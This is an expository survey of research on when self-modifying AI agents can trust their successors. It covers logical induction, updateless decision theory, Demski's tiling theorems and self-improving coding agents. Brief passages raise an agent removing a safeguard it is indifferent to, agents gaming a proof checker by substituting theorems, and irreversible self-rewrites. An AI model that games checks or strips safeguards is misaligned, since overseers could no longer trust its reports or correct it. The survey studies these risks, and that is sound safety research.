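Let *A* be "the fast pump setting is safe", and suppose the inductor assigns equal probability to tomorrow's price being 0.9 or 0.3. Set *p* at 0.8, with a margin of 0.05. Then *I* is 1 if the price is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.3, so today's expectation of *I* is 0.5. The theorem implies that the probability that *A* is true and tomorrow's price is 0.9 is at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.5 gives a probability of at least 80% that the setting is safe, given that tomorrow's price is 0.9. We can bring this bound as close to 90% as we like by moving *p* closer to 0.9 and shrinking the margin.

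A related theorem implies that today's price should match today's average estimate of the later price, which here is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The inductor can set this price without the argument that would raise it to 0.9. A proof-based predecessor fails here because it can't rely on a proof that nobody has found yet.

The theorem holds because a trader could profit from a market that broke it. Suppose the inductor valued *A* at only 70 cents, conditional on tomorrow's price being above 80 cents. A trader could buy shares today at 70 cents, with the purchase cancelled if tomorrow's price isn't above 80, and otherwise sell them tomorrow for at least 10 cents more than it paid. If this mispricing kept recurring, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

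The margin is needed for liar-type sentences. Let *A* now be "tomorrow's price for this sentence is below 0.5". If tomorrow's price is 0.5 or more, *A* is false, so it would be absurd to give *A* a probability of 0.5 on that supposition. With the margin, *I* is zero when the price is exactly 0.5. The inductor learns that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, so its expectation of *I* shrinks towards zero, and the theorem no longer requires anything absurd.

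The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular day. A trader exploits the market only if its possible profit grows without limit, so a logical inductor's prices could be nonsense for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect, and describe the algorithm as impractical. Demski and colleagues write that an inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything".

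The theorem is also about beliefs, and an inductor doesn't make decisions or choose which sentences deserve more thought. The later prices come from the same algorithm that sets today's, so an inductor would need some other reason, such as a record of good predictions, to trust a successor with a different design.

The criterion also doesn't prevent procrastination if a designer adds a rule for acting on the prices. Suppose the rule is to press the button unless "somebody will press it later" costs at least 99 cents. If nobody ever presses, that sentence is false, but no finite computation refutes it. A trader who bet against it might wait forever without being sure of winning, so the threat of exploitation may never bring the price down.

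### Treating a new thought as an observation

Bad early beliefs are a particular problem for updateless decision theory, which picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observation. In ordinary problems, the agent can consult the probabilities it started with, but a logical inductor's starting probabilities are close to arbitrary. It also isn't clear what counts as an observation when the agent changes its mind only because it has thought for longer.

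One answer is to count the inductor's new list of prices as the observation. But a sentence stating the whole list is much longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far, so the inductor has no sensible probabilities for what the next list will be. Demski and colleagues report an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat, called Bayesian logical induction, that supplies these probabilities.

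Eisenstat starts with an inductor whose prices already obey the basic laws of probability each day. He calls a sentence small on a given day if the market gives it a real price that day, and large otherwise. Large sentences can take any prices without spoiling the inductor, provided there are enough small ones. He uses this freedom to price sentences of the form "tomorrow's price list will be *Q*", after rounding prices so that there are only finitely many possible lists. The new prices have to meet two main conditions:

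- On the supposition that tomorrow's list will be *Q*, today's probability for any sentence is the price that *Q* gives it.
- Today's price for a sentence is the average of its prices on all the possible lists, weighted by how likely each list is.

In the pumping example, two lists are equally likely, and the price of "the fast setting is safe" is 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other. Today's price must be 0.6, the average of the two. When the inductor learns that the list with 0.9 is the real one, its price rises to 0.9, just as an ordinary Bayesian's probability changes after an observation. Eisenstat has built in the property that the self-trust theorem gives only approximately and eventually, so it now holds exactly, every day.

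But the conditions allow a bad solution, in which the inductor is certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. Its average expectation for tomorrow's prices then matches today's prices exactly, but it has given probability 0 to any change that does occur. Demski and colleagues point out that its beliefs about small sentences would probably conflict with this certainty, and they conclude that the construction needs further conditions. Consistency between today's and tomorrow's prices doesn't make either set accurate, so an inductor could defer perfectly to later beliefs that were still badly wrong.

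### Letting a better-informed source decide

Philosophers have studied the same relation between present and later opinions, usually without considering limits on computation. *Deference Done Right* lists your own future degrees of belief among the "experts" you might want to defer to, along with objective chances and highly rational people. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, under which you should be 90% confident of something on the supposition that you will later be 90% confident of it.

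Its defenders use a betting argument similar to the one about traders. Suppose you are only 70% confident of *A*, conditional on being 90% confident of it tomorrow. A bookmaker buys from you, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if *A* is true. The deal is cancelled if you don't reach 90% tomorrow. If you do, the bookmaker sells the ticket back to you for 90 cents, and you have lost 20 cents whether or not *A* is true. A side bet on whether you will reach 90% can turn this into a guaranteed loss. Critics reply that the argument assumes you are always certain what your own degrees of belief are.

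The principle also fails when you expect your later self to reason badly. If you know that after an evening of drinking you will be 90% confident that you can drive home safely, you shouldn't be 90% confident of it now.

Even a good expert causes problems for the reflection principle if it is modest, meaning that it isn't certain it deserves deference. An expert can be modest because it is unsure of its own opinions. Suppose you learn that the expert holds a particular set of opinions, *e*. The reflection principle tells you to adopt all of *e*. But you are now certain that the expert holds *e*, so *e* must include that certainty too. An expert that is only 80% sure of its own opinions can't meet this condition. The 2013 scheme is modest in this way, since it is never certain of the exact probability it gives to sentences like *G*.

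The standard repair, called New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned what its own opinions were. This rule is too permissive. For example, an adviser might be 10% confident that the fast setting is safe whenever it is safe, and 90% confident whenever it isn't, without knowing its own degree of confidence. If it learned that it was 10% confident, it could work out that the setting was safe. New Reflection therefore lets you defer to this adviser, even though it favours the wrong answer every time.

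*Deference done better* (2021), by Kevin Dorst and co-authors, proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of your own. It shows that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours. It is also equivalent to the principle that if you suppose the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate under that supposition must be at least *t*. This principle has almost the same form as the self-trust theorem, and the similarity suggests a way to get from trusting later beliefs to trusting later decisions.

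Suppose the fast setting gains 10 if it is safe and loses 20 if it isn't, while leaving the pumps alone is worth 0. At today's probability of 0.6, the fast setting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so an agent that has to choose today leaves the pumps alone. If it lets tomorrow's version choose, there is a 50% chance that the probability will be 0.9, which makes the fast setting worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and tomorrow's version will use it. If the probability is 0.3 instead, tomorrow's version will leave the pumps alone. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 7 = 3.5.

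This calculation assumes that the value of an action doesn't depend on who chooses it or on how they will choose later. The button problem violates that assumption, because the value of waiting depends on what later versions do. The calculation also assumes that tomorrow's version will use its beliefs to pursue the same goal as today's. A version that assigned the same probabilities but chose the fast setting only when it was probably unsafe would choose it when the probability of safety was 0.3, where its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11. Handing the decision to that version would be worth −5.5, however accurate its beliefs were.

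## When does an expected-utility maximiser leave its successor alone?

An agent that judges every change by its current goal has a reason to keep that goal, since a successor with a different goal would usually do badly by the current one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined agents that can rewrite both their goals and their behaviour. Even when the successor shares the agent's goal, the agent may want to change how the successor makes decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an expected-utility maximiser would not want to make such changes. They prove three main theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

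### Policies and soldering irons

The agent in these theorems has a policy covering every observation it might make, where an observation includes anything the agent remembers. Some actions are self-modifying, which means they force the agent to respond to certain other observations in certain ways. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, or it might only pretend to.

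The *effective policy* is what the agent ends up doing once its modifications have taken effect. Suppose the agent at the pumping station plans to solder its controller this evening, which will force it to use the fast setting tomorrow. Its policy for tomorrow, if nothing interferes, is to use the standard setting. Its effective policy is to pretend to solder this evening and to use the fast setting tomorrow. To find an effective policy in general, we replace each self-modifying action with its pretend counterpart, write in the responses it would have forced, and repeat until no self-modifying actions are left. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends in a single answer. This rules out modifications that undo one another in an endless loop, and requires every modification to work with certainty.

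In each theorem, the conclusion that the agent trusts itself means only that it never *strictly* prefers a self-modifying option. It may still be indifferent between modifying itself and not. If removing a safeguard makes no difference to expected utility, the theorems don't rule out the agent removing it. A designer could add a rule that breaks ties in favour of not self-modifying.

### Paying up after the coin has landed

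The theorems are about updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Counterfactual mugging is one of the problems that motivate it. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100 only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You know these rules, and the coin has landed heads.

An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses, because paying at this point only loses $10. So does one that follows evidential decision theory, which picks the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent of either kind that foresees the game would therefore want to modify its later self to pay. A UDT agent pays without any modification, because it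 chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it saw the coin.

Some philosophers don't accept that this counts against the other theories. They think UDT answers a question about the best policy, while causal and evidential decision theory answer one about the best action now, so the theories don't really disagree. Demski rejects this reconciliation in *Coherent Care* (2026), arguing that an agent is a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose, and that we should judge a way of deciding by how well it does on average over the whole problem. The reconciliation doesn't help much with tiling anyway, because an agent that thinks refusing will be the right action, but that paying is the better policy, still has a reason to rewire itself before the toss.

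UDT has a drawback of its own, which *Coherent Care* acknowledges. It needs a prior (the probabilities the agent had before observing anything), and a description of a decision problem doesn't supply one. It isn't obvious what a real agent's prior would be, or which mathematical truths it should already include.

### The red button and the green button

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses its response to each observation separately. When it receives an observation, it uses the prior to calculate the expected utility of responding to that observation with each available action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

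This can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask a UDT 1.0 agent to press a red or a green button. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second try, and ask again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it presses red on the other try, red is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 and green only 0.1 × $10 = $1, so it presses red. The same reasoning applies on both tries, so it ends up with $5 when it could have had $10. The agent prefers red whenever it thinks the chance of red on the other try is above two-thirds. The problem arises only because the agent knows which try it is on. If the two tries looked identical, one response would cover both, and the agent would press green.

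Suppose the agent has another option on its first try, which is to press green and also force itself to press green on the second try. This option is worth $10, so the agent takes it. UDT 1.0 doesn't tile here, even though both versions of the agent want the money and know the rules.

In 2010 Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies. Of the four policies here, green both times is worth $10, red both times is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. The agent picks green both times and doesn't need the extra option.

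### The first theorem: a whole policy at once

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs only one assumption, Policy Fairness, which requires that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An agent's payoff may depend on what it does, but not on how it came to do it. It is fair to penalise an agent for walking east, since it could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because otherwise the environment could penalise agents for not modifying themselves.

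The proof compares any self-modifying policy with its effective policy, which doesn't self-modify. Both have the same effective policy, so by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility, and the agent can't strictly prefer the one that modifies itself. At the pumping station, soldering the controller to the fast setting is no better than pretending to solder it and then choosing the fast setting.

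This result is nearly trivial, and it violates the Vingean principle because a single calculation has already settled tomorrow's response. In a funding request on Manifund, a website for financing projects, Demski points out that people could use a result like this to learn how to trust an AI system only if they knew exactly what it would do in every situation.

### The second theorem: assuming good decisions

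UDT 1.0 looks more promising, because it considers each response while still uncertain about the others. But the two-button example shows that a UDT 1.0 agent will sometimes prefer to modify itself, so a theorem has to exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues first exclude them by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's responses, considered separately, must look at least as good as the agent's actual response.

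The buttons violate this assumption. Pressing green both times is the better policy, but an agent that expects to press red on the other try thinks green is the worse response.

Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination together imply that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. Suppose it did at some observation. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to this observation must then look at least as good to the agent as the self-modifying action. But an effective policy contains only ordinary actions, so this contradicts the supposition.

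The agent no longer has to settle its whole policy at once. However, Policy Coordination nearly assumes the conclusion, because it guarantees that the agent never falls into the kind of trap that would make it want to change. Demski and colleagues call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The argument doesn't use the agent's method of making decisions, so the theorem doesn't explain why an agent should trust that method.

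### The third theorem: trusting a method

The third theorem is also about UDT 1.0, but in this one the agent reasons about how it will decide. The theorem needs five assumptions, and a small example helps to show what each one does.

This evening, the agent at the pumping station can inspect the pumps, solder its controller so that it must use the fast setting tomorrow, or pretend to solder it. If it leaves the controller alone, tomorrow's version of the agent will choose between the fast and standard settings. The table gives the value of each ordinary combination.

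| This evening | Fast setting tomorrow | Standard setting tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the pumps | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Pretend to solder | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The first assumption, Limited Self-Modification, is that a self-modifying action forces exactly one other response, and that the forced response isn't itself self-modifying. Soldering meets this condition. The agent can then argue as follows:

1. *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then using the fast setting anyway, which is 0.8.
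2. The best combination in the table must be worth at least as much. It is worth 0.9.
3. *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Suppose the agent knows only that tomorrow it will take "whichever action belongs to the best combination". It still expects at least 0.9 from its best ordinary action this evening.
4. *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the action belonging to the best combination is also the one that will look best tomorrow, considered separately.
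5. *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that tomorrow it will take the action that looks best, because that is how UDT 1.0 decides.
6. So its best ordinary action this evening is worth at least 0.9, without any rule for tomorrow. Soldering is worth only 0.8, and the agent leaves its controller alone.

The argument refers to tomorrow's action only as the output of a method. With four combinations, the agent could easily work out that tomorrow's setting will be the fast one, but the argument doesn't use that fact and would be the same with a million settings. The theorem is therefore Vingean, in that the agent decides its later choices need no modification because it understands how it will make them.

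### Knowing how good the next move will be

Faith in Joint Argmax is the most doubtful of these assumptions. "Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. The assumption requires the agent's estimate for "whatever turns out best" to be at least as high as the estimate it would have if it had already found the best combination. This is stronger than assuming the agent knows that the best action achieves the highest value available, which is true by definition. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

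Suppose tomorrow's version of the agent will choose among a thousand settings, and this evening the agent has had time to assess only the fast one, which is worth 0.8. Its own probabilities imply that another setting is worth 0.97, but it hasn't finished the calculation that would show this. The assumption requires the agent to expect at least 0.97 already. A more realistic agent might expect, from its record, about 0.75 from leaving the choice open. It would then prefer to solder the controller to the fast setting and give up the chance of 0.97.

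The theorem needs such a strong assumption because it covers every modification of this kind, including one that forces the best action. For a particular modification, a weaker assumption is enough. In this example, the agent would leave its controller alone if it expected more than 0.8 from tomorrow's choice, because that beats every alternative it can actually solder in. It doesn't need to know the exact value of the best setting.

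The assumption also sets no upper limit on the agent's estimate. An agent that expected all its future decisions to be perfect would satisfy it, however bad those decisions were. The agent would then leave itself alone, as the theorem predicts, but out of overconfidence. Determining whether a system's self-trust is justified would require an assumption that limits the estimate's error in both directions.

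### The other four assumptions

Limited Self-Modification excludes any rewrite of the agent's general way of thinking, so the third theorem doesn't cover the upgrade that caused the Löbian obstacle at the pumping station. That upgrade gave the successor a better suggester, which would change its response to almost every reading. Demski and colleagues call the restriction severe but believe it can be weakened significantly. They expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

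Fine-Grained Fairness can fail when other agents reason in the same way. Suppose a copy of the agent runs a neighbouring station and has no soldering iron. If the agent chooses the fast setting tomorrow after deliberating, the copy will probably choose it too, but the agent has less reason to expect this if it forces the fast setting this evening. When the result depends on both stations, the two cases may differ in value even though the agent's own behaviour looks the same.

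Action Coordination again excludes the case of the red and green buttons, where the best combination is green on both tries but the action that looks best separately may be red. This theorem improves on the second because the agent now has to combine this assumption with what it knows about its own method. An earlier version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, instead uses the coordination assumption that knowing one response never changes which other response is best.

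Knowledge of Decision Procedure requires the agent to be certain that it will follow UDT 1.0. No physical machine should be certain of that, since a fault or an intruder might interfere. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In the first paper, only a special class of actions affected the agent, and their effects were certain. Demski considers the second paper an incremental improvement.

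According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), this work grew out of Scott Garrabrant's idea of letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. That might help with coordination, since an agent on its second try at the buttons would have no difficulty if it had a note from the first try reading "I pressed green". Demski began with an informal proof sketch that turned out to be wrong, restarted several times, and used the AI model Claude 4 to help work out the details.

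The whole proof also depends on the agent forming expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to contradictions like the liar paradox. Demski and colleagues suggest restating the theorem within the 2013 scheme of Christiano and his co-authors, though they admit that the result would still be somewhat unrealistic.

### Learning how far to trust oneself

If an agent can't know how good its future decisions will be, perhaps it can learn. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note that builds on the third theorem, first allows the agent's estimate to fall short by up to a fixed amount. If the agent underestimates the best combination by at most 0.05, then no modification can look more than 0.05 better to it. The error doesn't grow in the later steps of the proof.

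The note then gives the agent a repeated decision problem, using the framework from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which is meant for agents that can't carry out every relevant calculation. Rival hypotheses each recommend a combination of actions and predict the reward. The agent tests them and learns which predictions hold up. Under the note's conditions, the agent's average shortfall tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does the average amount by which it prefers to modify itself.

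However, the average error can be small even when some errors are large. Suppose the agent is wrong by 0.5 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By day 10,000 it has made 100 such errors, so the average error is 100 × 0.5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005, and it keeps falling. But on any of those hundred days the agent might have wanted to rewrite itself, and one permanent rewrite would end the arrangement. For a predecessor deciding once whether to hand over control, a guarantee about each decision would be much more useful than one about the average.

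The basic version of the result also assumes that the agent's responses to different observations are statistically independent. The note offers two ways to drop this assumption. One is to settle for the best policy within a restricted class, which may not contain the best policy overall. The other is to have the agent commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. It can do this without making any real modifications, by testing the pretend versions instead. But some ordinary actions may be just as hard to reverse, and an agent can't flood the station repeatedly to measure how bad that is. The note also points out that an agent with only one step to take can't use this approach.

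A change that improves an agent's expected performance can also damage its ability to learn later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) calls this a "utility–learning tension". For example, the pumping station might run faster on most days if its controller stopped considering rare faults, but the controller would then have no way to learn from the first one. The same paper lists five things a self-modifying agent might change: the hypotheses it can represent, the way it updates them, its rule for accepting changes, its memory, and the way it receives reward. The third theorem doesn't cover most of these changes, because each would affect many responses at once. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) looks for limits on self-improvement in computability theory, the study of what any program can do, and treats the difficulties of tiling agents as related obstacles.

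### An agent that isn't sure it will swim

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) instead studies self-trust by starting with an agent that has unlimited computing power. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, plans its future actions and assumes it will carry them out, which can be a mistake. For example, a robot that cleans up nuclear disaster sites could enter rooms where radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. If it reasoned like AIXI, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

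Wyeth's agent chooses only its current action and predicts the rest of its behaviour from experience. It uses Solomonoff induction, which gives some probability to every pattern a program could produce and favours the simpler ones. The agent would normally be too complex to appear among those patterns, but a reflective oracle, the idealised device from the procrastination example, lets it include itself among them. It can then learn that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms and stay out of them.

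But an agent that predicts its own behaviour may predict it badly. In an example called "sink or swim", the agent stands on one island and would like to be on another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Say that staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it has only a 40% chance of choosing to swim, jumping in has an expected utility of 0.4, so it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

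Wyeth proposed that self-trust would solve this. Roughly, if the agent starts out confident enough that it faces the true environment and will keep choosing actions by the same method, its decisions should be almost as good as an ideal planner's. The environment has to be deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same results. The theorem would have been attractive because the agent would only need to believe that it will keep optimising one step at a time, not that its decisions are good.

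The proof doesn't work. Wyeth later marked the theorem "currently broken" and doubts that it is true as stated, though a special kind of oracle might allow a repair. The gap concerns actions the agent never takes. An agent that always stays on the shore can be 99% sure of its own method and be right about everything it observes. But that confidence rests on hypotheses under which it doesn't jump. If it considers jumping, those hypotheses no longer apply, and its forecast comes from the remaining 1%, which may imply that it will drown. So the original problem returns, because an agent can have well-founded confidence in what it usually does and still have no basis for predicting what it would do after an unusual choice, such as building a new kind of successor.

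### Beyond one agent with one known goal

In the Manifund request, Demski sets out four directions for extending tiling results. Only the first, logical uncertainty (he prefers "computational uncertainty"), has a tiling result so far, which Sam Eisenstat proved. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's research agenda, describes it as a limited result for a decision theory based on logical induction. It shows that, under a strong assumption about the agent's estimates, the agent eventually learns to trust its own choices over those of any sufficiently fast program, for a fixed number of steps. The program must choose its actions without observing the environment, so the agent in effect compares itself with something it could simulate.

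In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, one researcher had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". The third theorem partly supports this view, since it lets an agent trust a copy of its own method without descending theories or unexplained symbols. But the theorem assumes the agent has no computational limits, whereas the work on provability at least tried to take them into account.

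Combining UDT with realistic limits has proved hard, partly because a logical inductor's early beliefs make a poor prior. Demski and colleagues want a bounded agent to ignore its early beliefs when it has learned better, and they use another version of counterfactual mugging to show when that makes sense.

Omega's coin is now biased by an unknown amount, with every bias equally likely, and you see some practice tosses first. In one version, when the coin lands tails, Omega considers only what you would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. If the chance of heads given those tosses is *h*, paying is worth 100(1 − *h*) − 10*h* dollars. This is positive when *h* is below 10/11, so UDT 1.1 uses the evidence and pays only in that case. In another version, Omega gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses you might have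 seen. UDT 1.1 then ignores the practice tosses and pays just as it would for a fair coin.

UDT already learns from evidence in the ordinary way whenever its response to one observation doesn't affect what happens after other observations. Demski and colleagues would like a bounded agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way. That requires sensible beliefs about sentences such as "if my beliefs were exactly these, I would take this action". They conjecture that two further conditions would help. The first is that the expected sum of two quantities should equal the sum of their expectations. The second, which Martín Soto proposed, is that an agent that believes a general claim should also believe each instance of it. Soto and Demski had already built a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it wasn't very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

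The other three directions have no tiling theorems yet:

- *Unknown values.* In existing models of machines that learn what people want, the people usually know their own values. Demski would like to model a machine that serves people who are themselves unsure, by combining such models with a form of UDT that doesn't need to know its prior in advance.
- *Several stakeholders.* Andrew Critch has shown how an agent can serve people with different beliefs and goals in a Pareto-optimal way, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. This is a weak guarantee, since giving everything to one person can also be Pareto-optimal. Demski wants to show that each stakeholder could trust the agent, and that the result would not be catastrophic for any of them.
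- *Differing concepts.* Critch's model also assumes that everyone describes the world in the same terms. Demski has considered adding new kinds of shares to the market in logical induction as new concepts appear, but calls his ideas here "murky and speculative".

Demski can imagine the first problem being solved without giving significant insight into when humans should trust AI, because it deals mainly with machines whose values are already fixed. According to his MATS mentor profile, he now puts less weight on perfecting decision theory and more on modelling something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. In the new model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second. All three theorems in *Understanding Trust* use a single set of probabilities for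 both the agent that trusts and the agent it trusts, whereas two inductors have separate sets, which may not even be about the same concepts.

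## Does this theory apply to the AI systems being built now?

No leading AI company is building a suggester-verifier agent. Today's systems are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training, not on a list of axioms, and their builders test new versions instead of proving theorems about them. Demski concedes that tiling theorems are still far from giving practical advice. He adds that it often takes decades to find an application for research this abstract, though AI may soon be able to speed this up.

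### An objection from program verification

A machine-learning researcher who had also worked on program verification objected, in an online argument about MIRI's research, that an agent could avoid Löb's theorem as engineers do, by choosing designs that are easy to check. At the pumping station, the agent could divide the possible water levels into a few ranges and list every move between ranges that a new controller might cause. To be safe, the list would include some moves that could never happen. A simple program could then check whether any path leads to a flood. The researcher also found it unintuitive that Löb's theorem would obstruct human reasoning, and complained that MIRI had no concrete example of a system that it did obstruct.

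Another participant imagined a cake-baking AI in a box with a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might involve pressing the button. If the AI may rewrite its own code, the module needn't veto replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one, because one can prove directly that both give the same output for every list. Changes to the planner or to the module itself are harder to verify, because their effects depend on plans that don't exist yet.

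A MIRI researcher defended the work but admitted having only toy models and an informal picture of a real system. Nobody could write down a general AI, let alone a real self-rewriting one that ran into the obstacle.

The two sides eventually traced their disagreement to a hypothetical case in which a computer emulation of a careful person's brain tries to become far more intelligent, through billions of small changes, while keeping its values. The MIRI researcher expected it either to end up with very different values or to stop early, because ordinary reasoning couldn't make it confident enough in each change. Only formal proof looked reliable enough to the researcher. The critic thought some more humanlike kind of reasoning probably avoided Löb's theorem and was still safe enough.

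Neither could produce the reasoning they had in mind. The MIRI researcher's standard is demanding. If a single mistake is fatal, keeping the total risk of a billion independent changes to 1% means each can have only about a one in 100 billion chance of disaster. An agent that can notice a bad change and undo it can tolerate many more mistakes, so a lot depends on whether somebody outside the agent can still reverse what it does.

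### What remains without the proofs

Fallenstein and Soares used proof only as a model of trust based on general reasons, so the theory could still apply to today's systems even though they don't use proof. That depends on whether agents that reason in other ways face the same difficulties.

The procrastination paradox still arises, since agents that use probabilities can also forever leave the button for the next agent to press. Developers could make a similar mistake by releasing an AI system with a known flaw because the next version will be better at finding and fixing flaws. If the developers of every version reason this way, nobody fixes the flaw. The Löbian obstacle in its strict form is less likely to carry over, because the probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem is false and a logical inductor can learn to trust its later beliefs.

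The theory applies most closely to people reasoning about AI systems. People who let an AI system write the code that trains its successor have to decide whether to use the result without working out everything it will do. That puts them in the predecessor's position, however the successor is built. As in the example of the two doors, they need a value for *q*, the probability that the successor will choose well. They now estimate it mostly from tests, and the theory doesn't yet offer a better method.

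### Changes that carry their own proofs

Amin argues that proof deserves another try. Software that can modify itself got a bad reputation partly because checking the modifications was impractical. Since then, proof checkers have become practical for large programs, and language models can propose a change together with a proof about it. A small program, which Amin calls the gate, checks the proof before admitting the change, so people have to trust only the gate and not the model.

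Amin's worked example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules users can change while it runs. One user proposes that applying a number to other numbers should multiply them all, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate requires a proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning roughly that it adds new behaviour without disturbing the old. For example, (+ 1 2) must still give 3. The proof assistant Lean confirms the proof, and the gate admits the change. Another proposal would double every numerical result, turning the 3 into a 6, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects it.

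The proof guarantees that old programs still work, but not that the new behaviour is good. At a pumping station, the same policy could admit a new command that opened every valve at once, as long as the existing commands worked as before. It would presumably also block a correction to a command that had always given the wrong answer. The designers could choose a different policy, but they would have to state it formally, and "keep the town safe" has no agreed formal definition. Even a precise goal such as "the water never rises above four metres" requires a mathematical model of the river, and that model may be wrong.

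*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that, in its general model, a rule that accepts only proven improvements misses infinitely many real ones. This may not matter much if the rule still accepts enough good changes.

The gate's own policy raises a question more like the Löbian obstacle. In Amin's interpreter, users can change the policy too, but only through another gate one level up. Perrier (2026) observes in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that other designs for self-modifying systems also keep something fixed. The Gödel machine keeps the background against which it proves that a change is beneficial, and the test-based programs named after it keep the benchmark, the set of tasks used to score them. People can choose and maintain the fixed part, and so supply the trust from outside the system. A system that also replaced this part would need a reason to trust the replacement.

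Proofs can also certify an agent's answers instead of its rewrites. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that prove theorems and rewrite their own code. Because that code sits next to the scoring code, the final score doesn't depend on what the agents report about their own success. A program they can't edit rechecks each proof against the original theorem. It also rejects commands that would let an agent substitute an unrelated theorem for the one it was given. A rewrite may still make an agent worse at proving theorems, but the agent can't get credit for a proof it hasn't found.

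### Programs that keep what scores well

Most work on self-improving programs has replaced proof with testing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that in practice nobody can prove whether a change to an AI system will help. Even an apparently useful change, such as adding a testing tool, may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

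1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

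After 80 cycles, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks that involve changing existing Python software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the system hadn't used during the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of a SWE-bench sample and the improved one solved 59.5%. These models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

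Keeping the weaker agents helped. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. A version of the system that kept only its latest agent did less well, because one bad change made later improvements harder. A version in which the original agent made all the changes also did less well.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids most of the problem of Vingean reflection. The language model inside the agents never changes, and the agents can't modify the procedure that selects and tests them, so no agent has to decide whether to trust a more capable successor. An agent that hands over a real pumping station to its successor may be unable to undo a mistake, but here a bad rewrite adds a poor agent to an archive in an isolated environment, and the search can continue from another agent.

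The system does assume that an agent that scores better at coding will also be better at improving itself. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the designers of a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that this can be false. They rate an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that nobody has built yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate it, which brings back part of the original problem.

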